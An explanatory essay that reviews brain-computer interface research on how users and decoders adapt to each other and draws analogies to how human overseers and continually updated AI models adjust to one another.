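# What brain-computer interfaces teach about overseeing an AI that keeps learning

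## How an overseer and a learning AI come to adapt to each other

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device, such as a computer cursor, a speech synthesiser or a robotic arm. Engineers build BCIs mainly for people who have lost movement or speech, and closely related interfaces read muscle signals or body movements instead. The user has to learn how the machine responds. In many designs the machine is also learning how that user's signals relate to what the user wants, so each is learning about the other while both keep changing.

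Overseers of AI systems, meaning anyone who judges, corrects or approves a system's behaviour in training or in use, are in a similar position. They develop habits around the system while it changes in response to their judgements. Few studies have observed this mutual adaptation. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that both sides adapted in only seven. Neither side adapted in 23, and just eleven followed people for longer than a single episode. Brain-computer interface researchers have more evidence because they can study the user and the interface together in a laboratory, with a goal that everyone can see.

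### One cursor task

Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009), in *Bias, optimal linear estimation...*, worked with a rhesus monkey that had a 96-channel electrode array in its motor cortex, a region of the brain that drives movement. One of eight targets appeared on a circle 85 millimetres from a cursor in the middle of a display. The monkey had 1.75 seconds to move the cursor to the target by changing the activity of the recorded neurons, and it got a drink if it succeeded.

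The signal is a pattern of firing in a few dozen neurons that reflects the monkey's intention to reach the target. An algorithm called the decoder translates the signal into a command, in this case a cursor velocity, thirty times a second. The monkey watches the cursor move, and its next burst of firing reflects what it saw. Engineers call this a closed loop, in which the user sees the machine's output and adjusts to it at once. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, describes the same loop in people, with electrodes taped to the forearm and muscle contractions as the signal.

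The user also has a mapping, called the encoder, from intention to signal, and it changes as the user learns. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023) point out in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* that engineers can rewrite the decoder directly but can influence the encoder only by changing the decoder or the feedback. When the user and the machine change in response to each other, they are co-adapting. Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013) modelled this as a control problem with two agents, the encoder and the decoder, and in their simulations decoding improved as both adjusted.

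The terminology is inconsistent outside this field. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, note that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and a few of the studies they reviewed describe change on only one side.

### Why a decoder behaves differently in use

To fit a decoder, engineers need neural signals paired with known intentions. *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia* (Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues) describes one common way to get them, in which a person imagines controlling a cursor that is in fact moving by itself. The engineers then choose the decoder that best recovers the imagined movement from the recording. This is called open-loop fitting because the person never sees what the decoder would have done. The decoder that performs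 best on the recording is often not the best one in use, and a two-neuron example from Chase and colleagues makes it fairly easy to see why.

A motor neuron of the kind they model has a preferred direction. Its firing rate is roughly

rate = b + m cos θ

where b is the neuron's baseline rate, m is how strongly it responds, and θ is the angle between the direction the animal aims in and the direction the neuron prefers. The simplest decoder, the population vector algorithm, lets every neuron push the cursor in its own preferred direction, harder the further it fires above baseline. Now take one neuron that prefers straight right and another that prefers 45 degrees above that. The monkey aims right. The first neuron pushes with strength 1, the second with strength cos 45°, about 0.71, and the cursor heads off some 18 degrees too high.

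A monkey watching the screen can correct this error, though it remains in a test on recorded data. If the monkey aims 45 degrees below the target, the second neuron drops to its baseline and stops moving the cursor, and the first one moves it straight to the right at less than half the speed. In general, the cursor's direction is M times the aim, where the matrix M combines the neurons' tuning with the decoder's settings. A test on recorded data assumes that the user aims at the target t, but a user who has learned M aims at M⁻¹t instead, which cancels the directional error.

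Chase and colleagues compared the population-vector decoder with the optimal linear estimator, which removes the bias mathematically. In simulation, the estimator was far more accurate for a user who always aimed straight at the target, but the two decoders were equally accurate in direction for a user who had learned to re-aim. In an experiment with a real monkey, the animal hit every target while being switched back and forth between the decoders. When the researchers ran the signals from the population-vector blocks through the optimal linear estimator, the paths came out skewed, as expected if the monkey had been aiming off-target to compensate for the bias.

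This result comes from one animal that was already well trained, and its compensation had limits. It never evened out the speed differences between targets. The animal also would not work with the version of the estimator that is best in theory, which needs far more calibration data than the sessions supplied. Chase and colleagues report that the animal gave up in frustration after several attempts.

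Besides learning to re-aim, a user steers by correcting a movement already under way. Steering makes a decoder perform differently live than on recorded data, even when nobody has learned anything. Willett, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, cite a decoder that predicted recorded movements best when it pooled neural activity over 150 milliseconds but worked best live with 20 milliseconds, presumably because shorter windows let the user correct sooner. They built a model of a person steering with slightly delayed visual feedback, fitted it to a single block of cursor control, and used it to predict other blocks with different speed and smoothing settings. Across 134 blocks from three participants in a clinical trial, the model accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation on each measure of performance.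 Modelling the user therefore makes the gap between recorded and live performance predictable, at least in part. Madduri and colleagues observe that models like this one still leave out learning.

A decoder's score on recorded data can be a poor guide to how well it works in use. *Less is more*, a study of cursor control, found no correlation (r = −0.03) between how well a decoder reproduced its calibration data and how many targets users later hit. Speech interfaces raise the same difficulty. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Neurons to Conversation* that changing the delay or accuracy of the feedback can alter the neural activity itself, even when the task stays the same.

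### The overseer's loop

Imagine a programmer who approves the code changes an AI agent proposes. In the first week, the programmer reads every line. By the third week, the programmer has learned that the agent writes sound tests but often gets error handling wrong, so they skim the tests, read the error handling closely, and add a sentence about it to every request. The agent has changed too, because it keeps notes from earlier sessions, including the programmer's corrections. Then the agent's developer releases a new model that handles errors well but writes worse tests, and the programmer still skims the tests.

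The AI's side of this loop can change through further training, stored memory, or replacement by a new release. Much of the training that uses human judgement is preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark the better of two outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the AI so that the second model scores its outputs higher.

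*Co-Alignment* (2025) classes the method as one-way adaptation, of the AI to people. That fairly describes the algorithm, which treats the ratings as given, but the raters are also learning as they go. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) cites work in which users refined their own definition of a concept while teaching it to a model. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a person's picture of what the AI can do shifts during such teaching, along with the AI's model of what the person wants.

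Laid side by side, the parts of the two loops correspond like this.

| In the interface | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| User | Overseer |
| Signal: neural or muscle activity | Feedback: ratings, corrections, approvals, instructions |
| Encoder: how the user turns an intention into a signal | How the overseer turns a wish into a rating or a request |
| Decoder | AI model |
| Cursor movement that the user sees | Output that the overseer reads or tests |
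| Target on the screen | Intended behaviour |

"Feedback" means what the machine shows the person in interface research, but what the person gives the machine in AI training. The comparison is also imperfect, most obviously in the last row, because a target is a dot on a screen and intended behaviour is seldom so clearly defined.

If the correspondence holds at all, two of the difficulties above should carry over, though this is an inference that no experiment on overseers yet supports. First, a model's score on stored ratings should not reliably predict how well it works with people who can react to it. Second, it should be hard to tell whether the overseer or the model has changed. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, makes this point about an experiment with muscle signals, where the data show how user and decoder changed jointly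 but do not in general isolate the user's part. Suppose a programmer approved 80 per cent of an agent's changes in March and approves 95 per cent in June. The agent may have improved, or the programmer may have become less strict, and the approval rate alone cannot show which.

### Three timescales

Much of the disagreement about who should adapt depends on how quickly the change comes, so it helps to keep three speeds apart.

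Within a session, a user corrects the cursor from moment to moment and can also learn. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reports that when experimenters rotate the relation between neurons and movement, subjects counteract the rotation in tens to hundreds of trials, mostly by changing where they aim. The decoder can adapt this quickly too. *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control* (Carmena, 2013) describes a method of closed-loop decoder adaptation, which updates the decoder every one to two minutes while the person is using it. The nearest equivalent in AI use is a single conversation, where the person rewords requests and the model's replies depend on everything earlier in the exchange, although no training takes place.

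Recorded neural activity drifts across sessions, which is why implanted cursor interfaces need frequent recalibration, according to Wilson, Stein and colleagues in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*. On the human side, it takes several days to learn a new decoder from scratch, or any decoder that demands patterns of activity the brain was not already producing. Dadarlat and colleagues report that control improves after breaks as well as with practice. An AI system can also change across sessions through stored memory, and Moghaddam and Alipour mention agents that learn a user's preferences from the edits the user makes over many sessions. Over the same timescale, an overseer decides what no longer needs checking.

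When a developer releases a new model, the AI changes all at once. Something roughly similar happened in early brain-computer interface studies, where experimenters trained a new decoder at the start of every session. Carmena recounts that subjects could relearn a simple task within the day, but on harder tasks their performance varied from day to day and the skill never consolidated. Those experimenters at least replaced the decoder for one subject at a time, on their own schedule, whereas an AI developer replaces a model for a great many overseers at once, few of whom have any say in the date.

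### Who should adapt

Interface researchers have proposed three ways to divide the adapting between person and machine. The first is to keep the machine fixed and let the person learn it, as people learn to ride a bicycle. The second is to let the machine adapt to the person. Sam Burden, an engineer in Gillam's article, describes this aim as "making devices that adapt to you". The third is to let both adapt at a planned pace. Carmena, for instance, suggests adapting the decoder until performance reaches a certain level, then leaving it unchanged for a long time.

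Translated to AI, these become a frozen model that its overseers get to know well, a model that keeps adjusting to its overseers, and a schedule for when each side may change. Five questions divide them:

- When do two learners settle, and when do they go on chasing each other?
- Whose goal does the pair serve once it has settled?
- When does a pair drift into signals and habits that work between the two of them and that a newcomer to either side could not read?
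- How much adapting can people keep up, in time, effort and errors?
- How far does evidence from cursors and electrodes apply to the oversight of AI?

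## The case for a fixed machine and a person who learns it

The simplest reason to keep a decoder fixed is that a person who practises with it learns how that particular decoder responds, and some of the practice is wasted if it responds differently the next day. Monkeys that used the same decoder every day for weeks became skilled with it and retained that skill from one day to the next. There is also a mathematical argument that if engineers choose the decoder well enough at the start, it never needs to adapt, because the user's learning can provide the remaining improvement.

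### Nineteen days with one decoder

In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) trained two macaque monkeys to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. They fitted the decoder once, on the first day, while the monkey moved its arm in a robotic frame. The decoder was a linear regression that predicted shoulder and elbow angles from the firing of fifteen neurons in one animal and ten in the other. They then restrained the arm, let the neurons drive the cursor, and kept the decoder fixed for up to 19 days.

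The monkeys started badly and improved day by day. In the longest experiment, performance levelled off after day eight. By then the monkey was accurate within the first five minutes of a session, which suggests that it was recalling the skill rather than relearning it. Its neural activity had also settled, with 14 of the 15 neurons showing no significant change in preferred direction between days 9 and 19. Ganguly and Carmena call this stable pattern a prosthetic motor map. The monkey seemed to be using the whole map, because accuracy fell by more than half when they removed three neurons from the decoder.

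They then refitted the decoder to a fresh set of arm movements. Such refitted decoders predict arm movements about as well as the old one but give individual neurons slightly different weights. Performance dropped at once and recovered as soon as they restored the old decoder. When they refitted the decoder every day, performance varied from day to day and no stable map formed in the time they had.

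They also tried a shuffled decoder, with its weights scrambled so that it could no longer predict arm movements. They kept it fixed, and a monkey still learned to use it, completing 94 per cent of trials on days three to eight. In the long run, these animals did better with a fixed decoder, even a bad one, than with a good one that kept changing.

A user can learn more than one decoder. One monkey practised a second decoder daily alongside the one it knew, with colours on the screen marking which was in use. By the fourth day it completed 97.5 per cent of trials with one and 99 per cent with the other. Many neurons were tuned differently under each decoder, and the old map was intact. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) report that learning a second mapping can leave a trace in the neural activity a subject uses for the familiar one, without worsening performance with it.

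Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, finds the study very convincing on the monkeys' ability to learn but less convincing on what their neurons were doing. A decoder partly creates the tuning that researchers then measure. Suppose it moves the cursor by (a, b) for each spike from some neuron. Whenever the neuron fires more, the cursor goes further in that direction, so the neuron looks tuned to it even if its firing is meaningless. Correlated neurons also distort each other's apparent tuning. Lebedev also could not rule out that the monkeys drove the cursor by pressing against their arm restraints. But the case for a fixed machine needs little more than the findings about performance, which are the quick recall, the drop when the decoder's weights changed and the recovery when they were changed back.

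There is less evidence from people. In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) studied people learning to control an interface that reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They reported in a preprint that the range of activity patterns stretched when the decoder was fixed but not when they constantly recalibrated it. That fits the monkey results, since users have less reason to change their brain activity when the machine keeps adapting to them.

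*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man with a spinal cord injury who types by attempting finger movements. With practice he went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, while the decoder's accuracy stayed about the same, so the gain seems to have come from him. His engineers kept the decoder's structure fixed but recalibrated it daily, so his case is better evidence that human practice helps than that a decoder should be left untouched.

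### What a user can learn

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) found a fairly sharp limit on what two monkeys could learn in a few hours, although the shuffled decoder might suggest that a user can learn anything given a few days.

Sadtler and colleagues recorded about 90 neural units at once. Because neurons share inputs and influence one another, the activity of some rises and falls together, and most combinations of firing rates never occur. The researchers found that about ten dimensions captured the prominent patterns, and they call this smaller space the intrinsic manifold. Each day the monkey began with a decoder that suited its natural patterns, and then the researchers switched to one of two kinds of new decoder. A decoder inside the manifold mapped the same patterns to different cursor movements. A decoder outside the manifold required the neurons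 to vary together in ways they normally did not.

The monkeys had 400 to 600 trials with the new decoder. They regained good control when it lay inside the manifold and mostly failed to when it lay outside. After using an inside-manifold decoder, they were briefly worse with the original one, which is a standard sign of learning. They showed no such effect after using an outside-manifold decoder. Sadtler and colleagues had matched the two kinds of decoder for how much they disrupted control at first and how far each neuron's tuning would have to shift, so neither factor explains the difference.

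More time helps monkeys learn new patterns. Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys a decoder that required patterns outside their existing repertoire and let them practise over several sessions, with some coaching. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that the monkeys gained control after about a week, and that the recordings then contained new patterns. Ganguly and Carmena's monkey probably learned a scrambled decoder because it also had days to practise, although nobody measured how far that decoder lay outside its usual patterns.

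Erica Busch and colleagues reported the same limit in people in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026. *Scientists Let People Play Video Games Using Only Their Thoughts* (Dalton, 2026) describes the experiment. Healthy young adults lay in an MRI scanner and steered an avatar through a virtual arena with a joystick while the researchers recorded activity in brain regions involved in navigation. The researchers used these recordings to estimate each person's manifold. In three later sessions, a brain scan every two seconds set the avatar's direction instead of the joystick. People learned to steer in under an hour when the mapping used the strongest patterns in their own manifold. *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (University of Pittsburgh, 2026) reports that they also adapted quickly to a new mapping within their manifold but made little progress with one outside it.

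*Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback*, a conference paper on the project (Busch, Fincke and colleagues, 2024), reports that the 20 participants' brain activity had only a 20 per cent share of control over the avatar at the start. That share went up or down with their performance. This is not quite a test of a fixed machine, because the amount of help varied even though the mapping was fixed. Each participant also had only one session with the hard mapping, far less than the week that Oby's monkeys needed.

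Learning also depends on which part of the brain supplies the signals. Dadarlat and colleagues report that people and animals using signals from the posterior parietal cortex, which mainly represents the goals of movements, struggle with any mapping they cannot solve by re-aiming.

The case for a fixed machine still holds despite these limits, but it depends on which machine is used. A user may need only an hour or so to learn a decoder that requires patterns they already produce, but a week or more to learn one that requires new patterns.

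### The argument that a fixed decoder is enough

If the choice of decoder matters that much, perhaps an engineer could compute the best one before the user starts. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) argue in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that this is possible in principle, and that no decoder that adapts can then do better.

Let A be the encoder, D the decoder, and E(A, D) the average squared distance between where the user wants the cursor and where it goes. For any decoder, there is an encoder that minimizes this error, and vice versa.

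Seen this way, co-adaptation is a search in which the two sides take turns. The user changes A to suit the current D, the machine changes D to suit the new A, and in the ideal case the error falls or stays level each time. But an engineer can search the same set of pairs on a computer beforehand. If that search finds the pair (A*, D*) with the lowest error of all, then

E(A*, D*) ≤ E(A, D) for every pair (A, D) that co-adaptation could reach.

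The engineer installs D* and never changes it. The user learns A*, the best possible response to D*. Co-adaptation might reach the same pair but cannot reach a better one.

A user and a decoder that adapt to each other might well settle on a worse solution than they could have reached. For example, a user with a noisy channel and a quiet channel might begin by using only the noisy one. A decoder fitted to this user gives the quiet channel no weight, since it carries no information. The user then finds that the quiet channel does nothing and has no reason to try it, so the two stay perfectly matched to each other while using the wrong channel.

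Merel and colleagues carry out the calculation for a common kind of decoder, the Kalman filter, which combines the current signal with the previous cursor position:

signal: yₜ = A xₜ + noise

cursor: x̂ₜ = F yₜ + G x̂ₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the intended position, x̂ₜ is the decoded one, F sets how much the new signal counts and G sets how much the last position counts. Minimising the error alone gives a useless answer in which A grows without limit, because neurons that could fire infinitely hard would drown out any noise. So Merel and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the signal within realistic bounds and the pattern of activity close to the user's natural one. The computer then alternates between improving A and improving the decoder until it can improve neither. In trials with up to 200 channels, searches from different random starting points ended with different pairs of A and decoder but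 the same score, which is good evidence, though not proof, that they were not getting stuck.

The conclusion depends on three assumptions, which Merel and colleagues state openly: the engineer knows what the user is trying to achieve (here, minimising squared error), the engineer knows what the user is able to learn (the limit that Sadtler and colleagues were measuring), and a computer can solve the search. They reply that co-adaptive systems depend on the same assumptions without stating them, since a badly chosen update rule can slow or prevent the user's learning. This is fair, but a co-adaptive system continues to collect data about its user once it is in use, while a fixed decoder retains any mistake the engineer made about the user.

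They tested the idea on four people with a simulator. A motion-sensing camera tracked each person's hands, the movements drove six artificial "neural" channels with added noise, and a decoder turned those channels into the position of a cursor on a line. One decoder was fitted to people's natural left-and-right hand movements. The other was the pre-computed one, which relied on the less noisy channels. In one version of it, people had to move the right hand up and down to send the cursor left and right.

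After a few minutes of free practice, people nearly always reached targets faster with the pre-computed decoder. The exceptions included two people in one version who happened to move only one hand from the start, which drove the quiet channel. The two decoders performed about equally for them.

This shows that people can quickly learn an odd decoder if it is a good one. It does not test the main claim, because both decoders were fixed. The task also had only one dimension and was designed so that the assumptions about signal and noise were true.

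### A proof for the other side

Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, objects to the assumption that the machine knows what the user is trying to minimise. That may be reasonable for a cursor, Rabadi says, but not in general. A search engine that learns from a person's queries, for instance, never has direct access to what the person wanted. (Rabadi also describes Merel and colleagues as having shown that co-adaptation is at least as good as a fixed decoder, which is close to the reverse of what they claim. The objection does not depend on it.)

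Rabadi drops the assumption and adds up the user's losses over T steps, so that every mistake counts, including those made while learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, co-adaptation beats a given fixed decoder if

(total loss with co-adaptation) + ℓ M √(2T ln(2/δ)) < ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

Each ε is the lowest loss one should expect at that step from a person learning the fixed decoder. The middle term is a margin for chance variation. In that term, ℓ is the most that changing one output can change the total loss, and M measures how strongly later outputs depend on earlier ones, with M = 1 if they are independent.

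Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections, each either right or wrong, with independent outputs, and we accept a 5 per cent chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. The margin is then √(2 × 1,000 × ln 40), or about 86. Co-adaptation is guaranteed to do better only if the user makes at least 86 fewer mistakes with it than the lowest number expected with the fixed decoder. In a real closed loop, where each output affects the next, M is larger and so is the margin.

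This result is weaker than it may sound, because it shows only that co-adaptation does better than the fixed decoder if its losses are low enough, and gives no reason to expect that they will be. Rabadi admits that the right-hand side is generally not available, though one might estimate it from how fast people learn. The result also compares co-adaptation with a given fixed decoder, which could be a poor one, whereas Merel and colleagues compare it with the best fixed decoder.

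The two results are therefore compatible, since Merel and colleagues look at the control a user has once learning ends, and Rabadi counts the errors made before then. A fixed decoder could give the best final control and still lead to more errors during learning, perhaps enough that a person who needs the device today would prefer a decoder that adapts. Whether final control or early errors matter more depends on how long the user will keep the device and how soon they need it to work.

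### Signals that change by themselves

A more practical objection is that the recorded activity drifts. Electrodes pick up a slightly different set of neurons from one day to the next, so a decoder with fixed weights receives different input for the same intention.

Ganguly and Carmena avoided this problem by selecting stable neurons. They could record 75 to 100 neurons in a session, but they ran their main experiments on the ten or fifteen whose signals stayed the same for days or weeks. Such neurons appeared only several months after surgery. Losing three neurons cut accuracy by more than half, so a fixed decoder would not have lasted long on neurons that hadn't been selected for stability. Sadtler and colleagues could often start a session with one of their monkeys by reusing the previous day's decoder, but the other monkey's signals were too unstable.

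Dadarlat and colleagues note that the joint activity of many neurons drifts less than the activity of single neurons, so reading joint activity may help. *Characteristics and stability of sensorimotor activity driven by isolated-muscle group activation* found something similar in one person with a spinal cord injury. Signals from individual electrodes became less alike over hours and days, but no differences appeared at the network level.

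So a decoder that never changes may not give the user a fixed machine. The user learns how an intention moves the cursor, and keeping that relationship constant while the signal drifts may require regular recalibration. The argument of Merel and colleagues does not cover this case either, because they treat the statistics of the signal as known and steady. They accept that a complete system would need some way to track slower changes.

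### Holding an AI model still

AI systems have an advantage here because a stored model does not drift. Several developers offer dated versions of their models, which customers can keep using until the developer withdraws them. An overseer who stays with one version is in roughly the same position as Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys, because the machine will respond tomorrow much as it did today. Such an overseer would probably get better at predicting where the model fails, although the monkey experiment is not evidence of that.

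*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) considers how model updates affect people who make decisions after looking at an AI system's recommendation. To do this well, a person has to learn when the system tends to be wrong. An update can make the system more accurate overall while introducing errors in cases where the person has learned to trust it, and the team may then do worse than before.

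Suppose the programmer from the previous section reviews 100 code changes. The old model gets 80 right, and its 20 mistakes are all in error handling, which the programmer reads closely and corrects, so all 100 changes end up right. The new model gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are in the tests, which the programmer has learned to skim. The programmer misses them, so only 90 changes end up right, even though the new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one.

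Much the same thing happened when Ganguly and Carmena refitted their decoder. The new decoder was as good as the old one by the usual measure, but the monkey did worse with it because the monkey's skill was specific to the old weights.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits the user's earlier experience. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains. They propose retraining with an extra penalty for new errors, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, all ten mistakes in the tests are new errors. A developer can raise the penalty to protect the user's habits or lower it to gain accuracy. Ganguly and Carmena similarly suggest taking account of the weights already given to stable neurons when refitting a decoder, so that the user has less to relearn.

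The penalty is easiest to apply where each case has a known right answer. For a model that writes code or gives advice, a developer would first have to decide what counts as a new error, and two overseers may have come to rely on different behaviours. An easier precaution would be to tell people which version they are using. The monkey that kept two decoders apart could see from a colour on the screen which one was in use. A visible version label might help an overseer keep two sets of habits, though this is a guess.

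Freezing a model also preserves its faults, including those its overseer never notices. An overseer can learn to check for a known fault, but checking does not remove it. The optimisation argument offers little help, because it depends on someone being able to pick the right machine in advance. For an AI model, that would mean knowing what its overseers want and which mistakes they can learn to catch. Developers collect overseers' judgements largely because they do not already know what overseers want.

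## The case for a machine that follows the person

If an engineer cannot choose the right decoder in advance, the machine can estimate it from the person's signals during use. A new user may then get workable control within minutes rather than days, and the decoder can keep up as the recorded activity drifts. But to learn from a signal, the machine needs information about what the person was trying to do when they produced it. A target on the screen provides this in the laboratory, while at home only the user knows where the cursor should go.

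### Refitting a decoder in use

Closed-loop decoder adaptation repeats four steps. The machine records a batch of neural activity and cursor movement, often a minute or two long. It infers which movement the user intended at each moment, then fits a new decoder to map the neural activity to those inferred movements. Finally, it combines the new decoder with the old one, and the user continues with the combined decoder.

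According to Carmena, the inference in the second step can draw on the goals of the task, the decoder's own output, and error signals taken directly from the brain.

The simplest way to do the last step is a weighted average:

w_new = (1 − α) w_old + α w_batch

Here w is one of the decoder's parameters, w_batch is the value that best fits the latest batch, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the decoder is fixed, and with α = 1 each batch replaces everything before it. Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena (2016), in *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, note that researchers have used both full replacement and gradual change. SmoothBatch, the method Carmena describes, changes the decoder gradually.

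Suppose w is the number of millimetres the cursor moves to the right for each extra spike from one neuron. The current value is 2, the latest batch suggests 4, and α is 0.25. The new value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. If later batches also suggest 4, the value rises to about 2.9, then 3.2, then 3.4.

Now suppose the decoder has reached 4 and the machine misestimates what the user wanted during one batch, so that the best fit comes out at −4. Full replacement would make the neuron push the cursor the wrong way. Blending gives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2, which is too weak but still in the right direction. But blending also slows the decoder's response to real changes, and the choice of α affects whether the user and machine converge at all.

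### Starting from random weights

*Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* (Taylor, Helms Tillery and Schwartz, 2002) describes one of the first decoders to adapt to its user. Earlier work had assumed that a neuron's tuning stays the same whether an animal moves its arm or a cursor, but tuning changed when monkeys moved a cursor in three dimensions by brain activity alone. The researchers therefore used an algorithm that tracked these changes, and the monkeys made long sequences of movements with far fewer neurons than the researchers had expected to need.

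The algorithm could start without a recording of arm movements, which matters for people who are paralysed. It gave each neuron a random preferred direction, then repeatedly corrected these directions using the difference between where the cursor went and where the target was.

Helms Tillery, Taylor and Schwartz, in *The general utility of a neuroprosthetic device under direct cortical control*, used the same method to let a monkey feed itself with a robotic arm. About 40 neurons supplied the signal. Each day the weights started at random values and the monkey controlled the cursor badly, but after five to ten minutes the cursor was reasonably stable. The researchers then connected the robotic arm and let the algorithm make its final adjustments. The monkey then reached nearly every target with the arm, and in a typical 30-to-40-minute session it collected about 100 of the 140 pieces of food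 offered.

That is much faster than Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys, which took days to master a fixed decoder, but the two experiments used different tasks and numbers of neurons. Taylor and colleagues' best-known comparison does not isolate the effect of an adapting decoder either. Their monkeys hit 49 per cent of targets when they could see and correct the brain-controlled cursor, while Taylor and colleagues could reconstruct only 27 per cent of successful reaches from activity recorded during arm movements. This difference measures the benefit of seeing the cursor, and would probably appear with a fixed decoder too. The monkeys also improved with daily practice, so some of the progress came from their own learning.

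### Assuming that the user aims at the target

Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, inferred intention simply, by assuming that a monkey trying to reach a target always wants to move the cursor straight towards it, and wants the cursor to stay still once it is there. Many later decoders have used this method.

They trained the decoder in two stages. In the first, the monkey moved the cursor with its arm, and the researchers fitted an ordinary decoder to the arm movements and the neural activity. In the second, the monkey used that decoder to move the cursor by brain activity. The researchers kept the speed of each movement but rotated its direction:

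intended velocity = decoded speed × direction from cursor to target

and they set the intended velocity to zero whenever the cursor was on the target. If the cursor was travelling at 10 centimetres a second and heading 30 degrees to the left of the target, they recorded an intention to travel at 10 centimetres a second straight at it. They then fitted a second decoder to these corrected velocities, usually from a training set of about 500 reaches.

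The two monkeys reached targets at least twice as fast with the new decoder as with a standard one, and at 75 to 85 per cent of the speed of their own arms. Most of the improvement came from stopping the cursor on the target. With the standard decoder, the cursor arrived only slightly later but often overshot, and the monkey had to bring it back.

Gilja and colleagues had also changed the decoder to account for the effect of the cursor's position on neural activity, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from inferring intention. A follow-up, *Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces*, separated the two effects by testing variants of the algorithm. With the rest of the two-stage training unchanged, inferring intention raised the rate at which one monkey acquired targets by 37 per cent and the other's rate by 59 per cent.

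The assumption is obviously false in some situations, such as when a user has to steer around an obstacle. Gilja and colleagues tested this with one monkey, using a decoder they had trained only on straight reaches. In a task with barriers, the monkey completed 75 per cent of trials with the decoder and 77 per cent with its arm. The decoder could handle curved paths because the assumption was applied only to the training data. During use, the decoder had no information about targets and just translated neural activity into velocity. So the assumption has to be roughly true only while the decoder is learning.

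In *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis*, Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues (2015) later adapted the monkey system for two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates...*, a study of monkeys controlling prosthetic fingers, combined the same two-stage training with a small neural network. It reported 36 per cent higher throughput, a combined measure of speed and accuracy, than Gilja and colleagues' original type of decoder.

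Shanechi and colleagues point out a weakness in the rule. It corrects the direction of each movement but takes the speed from the decoder, and early in training the decoder's speeds may be wrong. They instead modelled the user as a controller that tries to keep three things small: the distance to the target, the cursor's speed (since the user must stop there), and the effort of the command. In symbols, the model minimises the sum over time of

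‖position − target‖² + w_v ‖velocity‖² + w_r ‖command‖²

where w_v and w_r set how much speed and effort count. The solution gives both a direction and a speed for the user's intention at each moment. In one monkey, decoders trained this way performed better than decoders trained with the rotation rule. Both methods still need to know where the target is.

### Recalibrating when only the user knows the target

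Engineers usually get known targets by asking the user to stop and follow a set of instructed movements. This is accurate, but the person cannot use the device for anything else during the procedure and must repeat it often. Using five years of recordings from T5, a man in a clinical trial, Wilson and colleagues measured what happens to a decoder that engineers don't recalibrate. Within one to two weeks, it typically added a constant push in one direction about four-fifths as strong as the man's own maximum effort, enough to make control almost impossible. Subtracting a running average removes most of that push, but it doesn't correct for slower changes in the neurons' preferred directions.

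There are two main ways to deal with this without asking the user to stop. One, published by Degenhart and colleagues in 2020, transforms the new signals to resemble the old ones. The algorithm finds a small number of activity patterns that many neurons shared on a reference day, when the decoder worked well. On a new day, it finds the shared patterns again and computes the rotation that best aligns them with the earlier ones, using the electrodes that have changed least as fixed points. The old decoder then receives signals in the form it was fitted to. This method doesn't require guessing what the user is doing, but it assumes that the patterns keep the same shape and differ mainly by a rotation.

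Wilson and colleagues instead inferred the target from the cursor's movement. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which something nobody can observe directly (here, the target) affects something they can observe (the cursor's path).

The algorithm divides the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, any of which could contain the target. It assumes that the target is very likely to stay where it is from one fiftieth of a second to the next, and that if it moves, it is equally likely to go to any other square. It also assumes that the cursor mostly heads towards the target, though its direction varies more when it is close. From a whole stretch of movement, the algorithm computes the most probable sequence of targets. Because it works backwards from the complete path, it can use the fact that a wandering cursor later settled in the top right corner to infer where the user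 was heading during the wandering.

The algorithm then fits a new decoder as though the user had been aiming at the inferred targets. It weights each moment by the highest probability on any one square, multiplied by itself, so moments when it can locate the target with confidence count for more. A moment with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, while one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.09 and hardly affects the result.

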